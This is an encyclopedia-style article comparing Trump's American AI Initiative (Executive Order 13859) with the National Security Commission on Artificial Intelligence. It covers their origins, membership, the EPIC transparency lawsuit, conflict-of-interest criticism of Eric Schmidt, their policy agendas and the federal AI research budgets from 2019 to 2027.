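# The American AI Initiative and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

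## How the two bodies were created and what each could do

The American AI Initiative was the US federal government's artificial intelligence strategy under President Donald Trump, who launched it on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body of 15 members, which Congress created in August 2018 to study what AI meant for American security and defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The two efforts dealt with many of the same subjects, including research funding and the supply of AI specialists. The commission's *Interim Report*, released on 4 November 2019, welcomed the order as a sound framework but added that it brought no additional resources.

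The order came without money partly for a legal reason. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies under him. Agency heads must carry it out as far as existing law allows, and a later president can revoke it. It cannot provide funds, because the Constitution leaves appropriations to Congress. A president who wants more money has to ask for it in his annual budget request. *Executive Order 13859* (Trump, 2019) therefore made its instructions "subject to the availability of appropriations". It told the heads of research agencies to consider AI a priority and to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", but gave no figure. It did set deadlines, giving the White House budget office 180 days to issue guidance on regulating AI and the Commerce Department 180 days to plan the government's part in technical standards. The White House Office of Science and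 Technology Policy (OSTP) led the initiative, and the Select Committee on AI, a group of senior research officials from across the government, coordinated it.

A congressional commission can recommend anything within its mandate, including spending that a president would never request, but no agency has to obey it. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a ruling on whether the commission had to open its meetings, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that NSCAI could not make final and binding decisions and saw no sign that it had subpoena power. The commissioners did have access to briefings, and had received more than 100 by the autumn of 2019, according to the complaint in that case.

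### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2018 | Trump signs the defense policy law that creates the commission |
| 18 January 2019 | Announcement of the commission's members |
| 11 February 2019 | Trump signs Executive Order 13859, launching the initiative |
| 11 March 2019 | The commission's first meeting |
| Late July 2019 | Initial report |
| 4 November 2019 | Interim report |
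| March 2021 | Final report |
| October 2021 | The commission closes |

Trump signed the order six months after the law, so the commission cannot have been a response to the initiative. Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto had already introduced a bill for such a body, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), on 9 May 2018. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) credits Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, as the key lawmaker behind the provision that became law.

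The commission's formal advice did not shape the order either. Congress had asked for an initial report within 180 days of the law's enactment, by 9 February 2019, two days before Trump signed the order. But the commissioners first met on 11 March, according to talking points the commission drew up afterwards, and they delivered the initial report in late July, according to HSToday, a homeland security news outlet. The interim report, due in August, followed in November.

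Congress originally set the commission to expire in October 2020. In the defense policy law for fiscal 2020, it extended the commission's term by a year and asked for the final report in March 2021. By then Trump had left office, so the commission, which had assessed his administration's strategy, delivered its full recommendations to the next administration.

### Section 1051 and the commission's members

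Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019 (Public Law 115-232), the annual US defense policy law. The section established "in the executive branch an independent Commission" to review advances in AI, machine learning and associated technologies, and to report its findings and recommendations to the president and Congress. The law provided up to $10 million from Defense Department funds, but the commission was not part of that department.

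The mandate narrowed between the May bill and the August law. Ernst and Cortez Masto had wanted the commissioners to consider the country's "national and economic security needs", with worker displacement, intellectual property theft and police use of AI among the topics. The enacted text refers to "national security and defense needs" and omits those three topics. The mandate was still broad, covering competitiveness, basic research, talent recruitment, the laws of war, ethics and data standards. The commissioners also chose to treat economic competitiveness as a component of national security, which largely explains why their work overlapped so heavily with a White House initiative for the whole economy.

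Congress chose 12 of the commission's 15 members, although it is often said to have chosen all of them. Judge Trevor McFadden (2019) described the appointments in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier ruling in the lawsuit over the commission's openness. The secretary of defense appointed two members and the secretary of commerce one. The chairman and senior minority member of the armed services, commerce and intelligence committees in each chamber appointed one member each. Trump's cabinet therefore filled three seats, and the two parties in Congress filled six each.

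When he signed the law, Trump (2018) welcomed the commission in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, but argued that the separation of powers barred a body with 12 legislative appointees from sitting in the executive branch, where Congress had put it. His administration would treat it "as an independent entity, separate from the executive branch". The objection was fairly routine. The statement raised constitutional concerns about more than 50 provisions of the law, and Anderson (2018), in *What to Make of Trump's NDAA Signing Statement*, found that the objection to congressional appointees in executive bodies followed a long-held executive branch position.

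Mac Thornberry, then the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Schmidt to one of the commission's congressional seats. Schmidt had run Google from 2001 to 2011 and was already advising the Pentagon on emerging technology as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which he led from 2016 to 2020. Work had overseen the Pentagon's daily business as deputy secretary and was known for the "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to restore the American military's lead over its rivals in conventional forces.

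Four other commissioners held senior posts at large technology companies:

- Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft's research labs
- Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services
- Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle
- Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google's cloud business

Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The remaining members came mostly from research institutes, universities, investment firms and former government service. They included Jason Matheny, who had directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office, and Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission.

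### Dealings between the commission and the White House

Trump's order assigned work to the budget office, OSTP, the Select Committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and several White House councils, but it did not mention the commission. His signing statement suggests this was probably because he considered the commission outside the executive branch, which left him no obvious basis for giving it tasks by executive order. The order and the law that created the commission also define AI differently. Congress defined it by kinds of system, such as one that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. Trump defined it as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", an odd definition that makes sense only in a document about what agencies should fund and do.

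Neither body reported to the other, but relations were friendly. In its 2019 talking points, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said it was working "in close collaboration with the White House", other agencies and Congress. The same papers include a statement from Stefanik, who hoped the administration's work would "align with the AI Commission's efforts" and with the advice still to come. Schmidt and Work opened the interim report by thanking the White House for being "generous with its time and insights".

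Talking points are written for publicity and it is easy to thank people in a preface, so none of this shows how much the two sides influenced each other. Individual careers are a more solid connection. Matheny had co-chaired the task force that wrote the 2016 federal AI research plan, which OSTP updated in 2019 and the commissioners praised as sensible. The American Prospect reported that, before joining the commission, Schmidt had urged the Trump administration to do more with AI.

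### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research and advocacy group, objected that the commission was making policy behind closed doors. EPIC said that none of the commission's plenary or working-group meetings was open to the public in its first year. In February 2019 the group asked the Defense Department for the commission's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public request government documents. It cited the launch of the American AI Initiative as one reason for urgency, since the commission's advice could influence AI policy in Congress and the executive branch. The department declined to speed up the request. In September EPIC wrote to the commission itself, received only an acknowledgement, and sued 16 days later.

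The government's main defense was that the commission was not an "agency" under FOIA because it only gave advice and had no substantial authority of its own. Its lawyers also argued that ruling otherwise would raise separation-of-powers problems. On 3 December 2019 McFadden rejected this defense based on the wording of the statute. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used those terms for the commission. The same law created a second commission, on cyberspace, and exempted that one from FOIA. EPIC answered the constitutional concern about congressional appointees by arguing that a purely advisory body with no independent authority does not violate the Appointments Clause.

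The government's lawyers then reversed their position and argued that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an "advisory committee" under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records. McFadden disagreed again on 1 June 2020. FOIA defines "agency" more broadly than the Advisory Committee Act does, and the commission met only the broader definition, so both laws could apply. He also thought that a commission Congress had set up to give the president recommendations was advisory on any commonsense reading.

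After the rulings, the commission began to hold public meetings and release records, according to EPIC (2021), and the parties settled in July 2021 (Bloomberg Law, *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved*, 2021). The interim report came out a month before the first ruling, so the commissioners had formed their published judgment of the White House initiative in private. The commission held open meetings before it published the final report.

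Critics also asked whose interests the chairman was serving. *'I Could Solve Most of Your Problems'*, published in the New York Times in May 2020, reported that Schmidt held $5.3 billion in Alphabet shares and was still on its payroll as an adviser at $1 a year. He had left the company's board only in June 2019, three months after the commission began work. Schmidt replied that he had followed the rules on conflicts, saying, "Everybody is rule-bound at the Pentagon, and we are too." Records that EPIC (2021) obtained through its lawsuit showed that his ethics disclosure to the commission ran to 38 pages, when such disclosures usually run to a dozen at most. The length gives some indication of how much he owned, but it is also evidence that he reported a good deal of it to the commission.

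The criticism continued after the commission closed. The Office of Senator Warren (2022) wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on 13 December 2022 about reports alleging that Schmidt had used both the Defense Innovation Board and the commission to further his financial interests, and asked for more information. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, later reported that his private foundation had put $17 million into an investment fund in 2019, while he was publicly warning about China's use of AI. Quartz explained that the money went to a feeder fund for Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio.

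Schmidt's indirect stake in Hillhouse is awkward given his warnings about China, but it does not suggest that he softened them. His earlier reply to the Times concerned his ties to Google and does not address that investment. His Alphabet shares are a more serious problem, because a commission that urged the government to buy and fund more AI was likely to help companies like Google, whatever its chairman intended. EPIC made a similar point about the seats held by executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defense contracts. Neither the shares nor the Hillhouse stake proves that Schmidt changed a particular recommendation to benefit his investments.

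In 2021 Schmidt cofounded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that grew out of the commission and continued its work. Fortune (2025) reported that he was still its chairman and main funder.

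## What each side proposed, and where they agreed and differed

The White House started from the view that the United States already led the world in AI, and that the government should protect the conditions behind that lead. In the order, Trump gave federal agencies six objectives:

- promote sustained investment in AI research, together with industry, universities and allies
- improve researchers' access to federal data, models and computing power
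- reduce barriers to the use of AI
- develop technical standards that make AI systems harder to attack and easier to trust
- train American workers, including federal employees, to develop and use AI
- draw up an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI from rival countries

*American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the strategy's Year One report from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest statement of the White House case. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, and his deputy, Lynne Parker, wrote in the opening letter that America would keep its lead "not through top-down government policies" but through the combined work of agencies, universities, companies and nonprofits. The report argued that because companies were already investing heavily in AI they could sell, federal money could go to problems without an early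 market, including the kind of fundamental research that had led, decades later, to the machine learning boom. The government could also share resources that only it had, such as large public datasets, and give companies consistent rules.

Parker defended the strategy on 10 January 2020 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on a panel with Work and Olivia Zetter, the commission's director of research and analysis. According to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020), Parker considered poor access to data America's greatest weakness against China. She did not want to match China's data collection, which she thought contrary to American values. Instead, she favored research into AI that needs fewer examples. She pointed out that a small child who has seen a fish in a picture book can recognize a real one at the aquarium, while the AI systems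 of the day needed far more data. Until that research succeeded, she suggested, agencies could release more of their own data under secure conditions.

Agencies met some of the order's deadlines and missed others. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published its plan for technical standards on time, in August 2019. The White House budget office asked the public which federal data to improve in July 2019, two months late, and released draft guidance on regulation in January 2020, five months after the final version was due.

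### The commission's case

Members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also thought that the United States led in AI, but they doubted that its armed forces and intelligence agencies were benefiting much from it. Their interim report found that the country was not turning its "broad national AI strengths and AI strategy statements" into specific national security advantages. Senior officials had endorsed AI and hundreds of promising projects were under way, but key departments had not yet fully acted on the strategies.

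The commissioners traced the problem to a change in where new technology comes from. During the Cold War, defense research produced technologies such as GPS and the internet, which companies later built on. With AI, the companies were ahead, and the Pentagon had to adopt their products. It was poorly prepared to do so because some of its computer systems were decades old, its purchasing rules suited large hardware projects, and few officials understood the technology. Many AI companies also thought government business was more trouble than it was worth.

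In making the White House's case, Kratsios and Parker relied on the strength of American companies and universities, but a strong private sector does little for a military that cannot buy or install what companies make.

Zetter counted 27 preliminary judgments in the interim report. The commissioners grouped them under five lines of effort: investing in research, applying AI to national security missions, training and recruiting specialists, protecting and building on American technology, and organizing cooperation with allies.

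### What the commissioners thought of the order

The commissioners' comments on the order were brief and mostly favorable. In their survey of AI in government, they listed it first among the strategy documents that recognized AI's importance for national security. The interim report's chapter on research called the order "a sound policy framework". The commissioners also praised two related measures, the 2019 update of the federal AI research plan and a new system for tracking what civilian agencies spent on AI.

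The commissioners criticized all three measures together, writing that they "do not provide additional resources" and do not specify which research matters most for national security. The commissioners offered some examples, such as algorithms that can learn from little data, computing for troops with unreliable communications, and defenses against attacks on AI systems. Companies selling to consumers have less reason to work on these.

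The White House accepted that last point, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy also wrote that industry was unlikely to solve problems specific to one agency's needs. But the office had deliberately left research agendas to the agencies, reasoning that each had its own mission, expertise and budget. The commissioners wanted a senior executive branch official to coordinate the national security priorities. They said they were not ready to rank investments themselves, which weakens the complaint a little.

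At the CNAS event two months later, both commission speakers emphasized agreement. Work said the White House was starting to "lead the charge", and Zetter credited it with "immense top-down leadership". Some courtesy was to be expected because they were sharing a platform with Parker, but their remarks also fit the interim report, which mostly blames departments and agencies for slow progress.

The commission's final report in March 2021 was much harsher. Its chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* cites Trump's order as an example of documents that stressed AI research while the country lacked a comprehensive plan. The commissioners wrote that "nowhere can one find a strategy coupled with the organization and resources" to win. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work concluded that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

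Parker had told the CNAS audience the opposite: "We clearly do have a national strategy on AI." The two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by "strategy." Parker meant a set of policies, each with work in progress, and by that standard she was right. The commissioners counted something as a strategy only if it came with money and an organization able to settle conflicts between departments, and the order provided neither.

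### The two agendas compared

Zetter's description of the two sides as aligned was still accurate on many points. Both wanted more AI research, a better-trained workforce and closer work with industry and allies, and both included civil liberties and privacy among their aims. They also took a similar view of China's data. The commissioners thought China's advantage in data might be smaller than many people assumed, because better algorithms and artificially generated data would reduce the need for huge collections.

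| Subject | American AI Initiative | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Keep the national lead in AI research and industry | Turn that lead into military and intelligence capability |
| Research | Priority for AI in agency budgets | Much higher spending, with national security priorities |
| Data and computing | Federal resources for outside researchers | The same, plus repair of the Pentagon's own data systems |
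| Civilian regulation | Common guidance for all agencies | No proposal |
| Military adoption | A matter for the Pentagon's own strategy | Faster purchasing and approvals, with pressure from senior leaders |
| Workforce | Training, with an emphasis on Americans | Training, plus recruitment at home and abroad |
| Technology protection | An action plan, possibly classified | Allied controls on chip-making equipment |
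| Allies | Shared principles and open markets | Shared data and research, and compatible military systems |
| Coordination | Select Committee on AI, under OSTP | From 2021, a proposed council under the vice president |

### Civilian rules and open data

Regulation took up a large part of the order but almost none of the interim report. The guidance Trump had ordered from the budget office was also meant to lower barriers to the use of AI. Agencies with regulatory powers would then have 180 days to plan how to follow it.

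Parker told the CNAS audience that the draft guidance had "teeth" because agencies must send proposed rules through the budget office, which could hold them to the guidance. She argued that a common federal approach would help prevent a patchwork of state and local rules. Each agency would still decide what its field required, since driverless cars and mortgage loans raise different problems, and some uses of AI might need no new rules.

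The commissioners proposed no alternative to the White House's approach to civilian AI rules, mostly because their mandate was national security. They mentioned low regulation as one reason so many leading AI startups were American, so they probably had little disagreement with that approach.

The two sides differed in emphasis on data. Trump directed all agencies to review their data and models for anything that outside researchers could use, subject to privacy and security. In one early project, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Highway Administration worked on privacy techniques that would let researchers use a highway research dataset remotely. The commissioners supported this kind of sharing but worried more about data that the military itself could not use. The Pentagon collected information from sensors all over the world, but much of it was unlabeled or stored on separate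 networks. In some cases, contracts prevented the government from using it.

### Military adoption

The commissioners' interim report illustrated the problem with an AI application that takes two weeks to develop. Its developers might then wait more than six months for permission to share the necessary data, another six months to a year for approval to run it on an existing platform or network, and several more months for software updates. Together, these delays would add up to at least a year before anyone could use the application.

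The commissioners based this hypothetical example on conversations with people in the military services, laboratories and intelligence agencies, who said that policy and purchasing rules caused nearly all delays. They did not name a program that had gone through these steps. They also did not separate pointless delay from checks that protect secrets or catch dangerous faults, a distinction that matters for deciding which approvals to cut.

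Work's remarks at the CNAS event strengthen the complaint. He said the Pentagon had announced a broad move toward AI-enabled autonomous systems in November 2014, and that the most charitable word for its progress since then was "modest." Work, who was deputy secretary for part of that period, accepted some of the blame. By his account, the slow adoption began before Trump took office. An order mainly about research and civilian policy seems unlikely to have fixed it.

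The commissioners wanted pressure from above, with senior officials taking charge of their own departments. By one estimate the Pentagon had more than 600 active AI projects, but it was struggling to turn experiments into permanent programs. Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, created in June 2018, was supposed to help, and the commissioners thought that it also needed strong support from the department's leaders. When Kratsios and Parker expressed the White House's dislike of "top-down government policies", they were describing the national economy, so the two sides were talking about different things.

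The commissioners acknowledged that faster adoption carries risks. They reported that some technologists and ethicists wanted the military to slow down or give up AI altogether, because they feared a catastrophic accident or an unstable crisis. The commissioners preferred to field systems early and improve them through constant testing, and they warned officials not to use technical hurdles as "excuses for inaction". They had not yet reached a position on lethal autonomous weapons.

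The initiative included some work on defense. The Year One report lists the Pentagon's 2019 AI strategy and its 2020 ethics principles among the government's achievements. Parker added that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was one of the first clients of a new federal center for spreading good practice in using AI. But Trump's order did not change the military purchasing rules, which the commissioners considered the main obstacle.

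### Technology protection and export controls

Both sides wanted to stop rival countries from acquiring sensitive American technology. Trump assigned this job to his national security adviser, who was to work with OSTP on an action plan within 120 days. A related presidential memorandum, signed the same day as the order, set out the process. The plan could be classified in full or in part, and the order does not indicate its contents. The public record therefore understates how much the White House was doing about national security, and outsiders cannot judge by how much.

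The commissioners openly proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chip-making equipment together, which could preserve a large advantage over China. AI depends on advanced chips, which depend on highly specialized manufacturing equipment, and companies in the three countries made up about 90 percent of the equipment industry. The commissioners warned that if Washington acted alone, it would hurt American companies and push research abroad without measurably reducing what adversaries could buy.

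They recognized that American companies could lose customers and suppliers even under joint controls, and that the government might have to support chip research to compensate. Industry and academic leaders had also warned the commission that keeping hardware from China could speed up Chinese efforts to develop an alternative.

The commissioners doubted that traditional export controls would work well for AI software. Such controls apply to listed items, but much AI code is public and the same program can have many uses. They suggested looking more closely at who was buying a product and how they would use it, though this would take more staff. In January 2020 the government went ahead with a traditional control, restricting exports of software for training AI to analyze geospatial images. Work mentioned the rule at the CNAS event without criticizing it.

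The commissioners disagreed about how far to separate American AI research from China's. Work described a "heated debate" between members who thought open research would spread anyway and others who thought the ties had become too close. By 2021 they had settled on what NSCAI called "targeted disentanglement", which meant cutting selected ties while continuing to trade and do research with China.

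### Who should lead

The initiative relied on the Select Committee on AI, which also advised the White House on research priorities. One subcommittee carried out the committee's decisions, and a working group of technical experts compiled the spending figures. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy saw the arrangement as a way to combine the agencies' strengths, such as the Energy Department's powerful computers and the National Institutes of Health's medical expertise.

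The commissioners thought a committee of research officials was too narrow for the decisions ahead. A ban on selling chip-making equipment, for instance, affects military strength, company profits and scientific research at once. Separate White House councils dealt with security, economics and science, and only the president or vice president could settle a dispute between them. NSCAI complained that this left "endless room for gadflies to run the gaps" and influence the president. It proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president and run day to day by a new presidential assistant.

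NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) includes a draft executive order for the council. The draft names 16 members, including the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The council would write a national technology strategy every year and work with the budget office to align agencies' budgets with it. That budget role is the biggest difference from Trump's order, which let each agency decide how much to spend on AI.

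The proposed council would still have had limited power. The draft barred it from interfering with existing lines of authority, and the commissioners did not intend it to replace the older councils or the committees under OSTP. The draft ends with the same condition as Trump's order, that everything depends on the money Congress provides. The council's main advantage would have been rank, since cabinet secretaries are more likely to listen to a vice president than to a science adviser.

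The commissioners' diagnosis had some outside support. CNAS (2021) judged that the White House's security, economic and science offices were not fully equipped, as then organized, to carry out a national technology strategy. Work had once been chief executive of CNAS, so its support was not entirely independent.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, put federal coordination of AI into statute. This gave the initiative's approach a firmer legal footing, because a later president could revoke Trump's order but could not repeal the act. That month the administration enlarged the Select Committee and made it permanent, according to the White House, and it became the senior coordinating body under the act. Its work now included overseeing a joint annual AI budget across agencies and helping to coordinate a network of national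 AI research institutes. The commissioners' council was still only a proposal when they published their final report two months later.

The question of who should lead came up again in October 2026, when Trump announced a White House task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, listed the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. Later that month Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, urged Congress to create a new bipartisan commission on AI and give it six months to produce a first report.

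## The disagreement over research budgets

In early 2020, Trump and the commissioners both proposed doubling what civilian agencies spent on AI research. They disagreed about whether the money should come from other research budgets and, from 2021, about how much was enough.

### How section 4 of the order works

Section 4 of Trump's order requires the heads of agencies that fund or carry out research to take several steps each year. They must treat AI as a research priority, as far as that suits the agency's mission and follows the yearly memoranda in which the White House budget office and OSTP name the president's research priorities. They must also budget an "appropriate" amount for AI. After the president sends his budget request to Congress, they must report how they plan to carry out the priority. Within 90 days after Congress appropriates the money, they must identify the programs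 involved and estimate what each will spend on AI.

The order sets no minimum and depends on appropriations, so an agency head could do all this without spending more. It also leaves the budget office free to reduce whatever an agency proposes.

Still, a president can redirect effort within existing budgets sooner than he can persuade Congress to enlarge them. Companies were also spending far more than civilian agencies could. The commission itself noted that the five largest American technology firms together spent more on research and development each year than the Defense Department. This private spending supported the White House's view that federal money should go to subjects companies neglected.

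The order also made federal spending on AI research easier to track. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, says it created a separate budget category for AI and began annual reports on it in response to the order. The first count, for the fiscal 2020 request, came to $973 million outside defense, made up of $654 million for research mainly about AI and $319 million for AI work in other categories, such as robotics. The commissioners criticized the budget using a figure produced because of Trump's order.

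An agency can raise its tracked total by relabeling work it was already doing. In 2020, the commissioners complained that OSTP would not release the breakdown by agency until the summer, too late to help Congress much with appropriations.

### The evidence in the interim report

The $973 million was for the fiscal year that began in October 2019. For comparison, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, had committed $2 billion over five years to a single AI campaign.

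The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that the funding requested for core AI research outside defense was less than 2 percent above the estimated 2019 level. In a footnote, the commissioners conceded that no definitive figures existed for earlier years, because agencies had only just begun to report AI separately. The growth rate is therefore too unreliable to show much more than that the request was not a large increase.

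In the same request, the White House revealed more about its priorities by proposing to cut all federal research and development by 5 percent and basic research by 10 percent. Congress could reject these cuts, so they do not show how much funding researchers lost. The commissioners saw them as part of a long decline in federal research spending, from 1.86 percent of the economy in 1964 to 0.61 percent in 2017. The economy grew enormously over that period, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean less money.

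The commissioners' best evidence came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which manages 85 percent of federal funding for academic computer science. In 2018 NSF spent $165 million on core AI research and could not fund another $185 million worth of proposals that its reviewers had rated competitive or highly competitive. In 2017 it spent $122 million and left $174 million worth unfunded. NSF would have had to double its budget for basic AI research to fund the best proposals. It supplied these figures and stood to gain from a bigger budget, but the ratings came from its normal peer review. The figures make a good case for giving this one agency roughly $200 million more a year.

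The comparison with China was much less certain. The commissioners wrote that federal funding had not kept pace with "aggressive investments by competitors", but also noted that estimates of China's public spending on AI research ranged from a few billion dollars to tens of billions.

They concluded that the country needed investments "multiple times greater than current levels", but they named no sum.

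Plans for research centers differed widely in scale. NSF intended to launch six AI institutes in 2020, each with $4 million a year for five years and an option to extend for another five. A consortium of computing researchers had proposed a series of national AI centers and labs, funded at $100 million a year for at least ten years. If the consortium meant that sum for each center, each would have received at least $1 billion, compared with $20 million for an NSF institute in its first five years. The commissioners listed the proposal among several ideas they were examining but did not endorse it.

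The institutes went ahead on the smaller scale. Peterson (2021) reported in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* that NSF had made five awards in 2020 and the Agriculture Department two, with about eight more planned for 2021. By NITRD's count, the whole NSF-led network received $118.5 million in fiscal 2023 and $69 million in 2024.

### Two plans to double the budget

On 11 February 2020, a year to the day after Trump signed the order, the White House promised to double spending on non-defense AI research by fiscal 2022. The commissioners called the new budget a step in the right direction. But the same budget would have cut total federal research and development by 9 percent, or $13.8 billion, including cuts to agencies that do AI research.

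The commissioners published their first dollar figures the next month, in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). They asked Congress to add about $1 billion immediately, which would bring non-defense AI research to roughly $2 billion in fiscal 2021, a year ahead of the White House's target. The memo also listed what the White House wanted to add and cut:

| Recipient | White House: extra for AI | Commission: extra for AI | White House: overall cut |
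|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $350 million | $450 million | 6% |
| Energy Department | $54 million | $300 million | 17% at its Office of Science |
| National Institutes of Health | $50 million | $125 million | 7% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | None listed | $50 million | 19% |
| NASA | None listed | $75 million | None listed |
| Agriculture Department | $100 million | None | None listed |
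| Fellowships and training | $50 million, shared with quantum science | $100 million | None listed |

The commission's items add up to $1.1 billion, but some of that counts as defense spending, including $100 million for the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

By March 2020, the White House and the commission nearly agreed on how much to increase AI research funding, but they still disagreed about funding for the rest of science. Under the White House plan, NSF would have funded more AI research from a smaller total budget, leaving less for other fields. The commissioners wanted Congress to raise the agencies' total budgets and ensure that the money went to new work, not "re-labeled existing efforts". They argued that AI relies on advances in other fields, such as mathematics, and that much of its value comes from its use across the sciences. For defense, however, they expected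 the Pentagon to pay for their proposals out of its existing total budget.

The doubling happened early at NSF. Peterson reported that Congress allowed the agency to spend up to $868 million on AI in fiscal 2021, the amount it had requested and twice what it had spent in 2019.

### From $2 billion to $32 billion

A year later the commissioners asked for far more. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to the final report of March 2021, proposed spending $2 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2022 and doubling the amount every year until 2026. The table below compares that proposal with the official counts, minus the Pentagon's share. The figure for 2023 comes from NITRD (2024) and the later ones from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

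| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Running total | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | $2 billion | – |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $14 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $62 billion | $2.2 billion (request) |

More than half of the $62 billion would have come in the last year. MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding* reported that the final figure was chosen partly because it would bring AI close to federal spending on biomedical research. That comparison shows how important the commissioners thought AI was, but not how much AI research the country's scientists could usefully do.

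In the March 2020 memo, NSCAI had wanted a first increase that "does not flood the environment", followed by gradual growth. A sixteenfold rise in four years does not seem gradual. The proposals that NSF could not fund in 2018 support the first doubling but not the four after it. But the commissioners described all their sums as initial estimates and wanted a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, to distribute part of the money. Schmidt and Work thought the total might still be too low. Peterson quoted their expectation of "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years".

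Congress had just approved much smaller sums in the National AI Initiative Act. The act authorized $868 million for NSF in fiscal 2021, rising to $1.06 billion in 2025. Over the same period, the Energy Department's authorization rose from $200 million to $262 million, and that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology reached $93 million. The total for the three agencies in 2025 was about $1.4 billion, while the commission wanted $16 billion across the civilian agencies that year. Congress still had to appropriate the money before the agencies could spend it.

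Actual spending rose above the amounts in the act but fell far short of what the commission recommended. The $3.3 billion for 2025 is about a fifth of the commission's target for that year, but more than three times the $973 million requested for 2020. On paper, then, the government met the interim report's demand for investment "multiple times greater" than before.

Some of that growth may come from changes in counting. In November 2024 NITRD put all federal AI research in fiscal 2024, including defense, at about $3.0 billion, and in May 2026 it put the same year at $3.9 billion. Agencies had replaced planned amounts with actual ones in the meantime, but the Energy Department's figure more than doubled, which suggests that the department also changed what it counted. No one can say how much of the increase was new research until someone applies one definition to every year since 2019.

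### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

Trump's second administration returned to the 2020 approach of favoring AI while requesting less science funding overall. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the fiscal 2026 request would reduce federal research and development funding by 6 percent, to $181.4 billion. Blevins, Angert and Gallo (2025) saw a shift in the request from civilian agencies to the military. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the White House wanted to cut NSF's budget by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, while keeping AI and quantum research at current levels.

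The official figures do not match that promise. In NITRD's tables, NSF's AI research funding falls from $890 million in 2025 to $517 million in the 2026 request. In its own budget request, NSF proposed cutting AI funding in its computer science directorate from $342 million in 2024 to $285 million and raising it in biology from $20 million to $50 million. The White House probably had a narrower set of programs in mind than NITRD counts.

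For 2026, the civilian agencies requested about a third less for AI research than they were estimated to spend in 2025. NITRD said this was partly because agencies tend to spend more on priority subjects than they first request. Comparing the requests for each year is fairer, and still shows a fall, from about $2.6 billion for 2025 to $2.2 billion for 2026.

Congress did not accept the wider cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress gave all five of the agencies reviewed more for 2026 than the president had requested. Actual AI spending in 2026 was therefore probably higher than $2.2 billion, but the May 2026 tables give only the request.

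For fiscal 2027, the White House (2025) told agencies that its research priorities would make America the "unrivaled world leader" in technologies including AI. George Mason University reported that the budget request that followed would again have cut NSF by more than half, to $4 billion. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* described the administration and Congress as still divided, since the administration had renewed and in some cases deepened its proposed cuts after Congress largely preserved research funding the year before.

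### Whether American leadership depended on the money

The commissioners warned in 2019 that American leadership in AI "may be at risk sooner than is currently appreciated". Civilian agencies then received a fraction of the funding the commission recommended, and the United States kept its lead. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from American companies, while the best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind.

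Private money largely explains this. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, put private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, over thirty times what civilian agencies spent on AI research. The ratio overstates the gap in research spending, because private investment also pays for turning research into products. But even the $32 billion the commissioners wanted for 2026 would have been less than a third of private investment in 2024.

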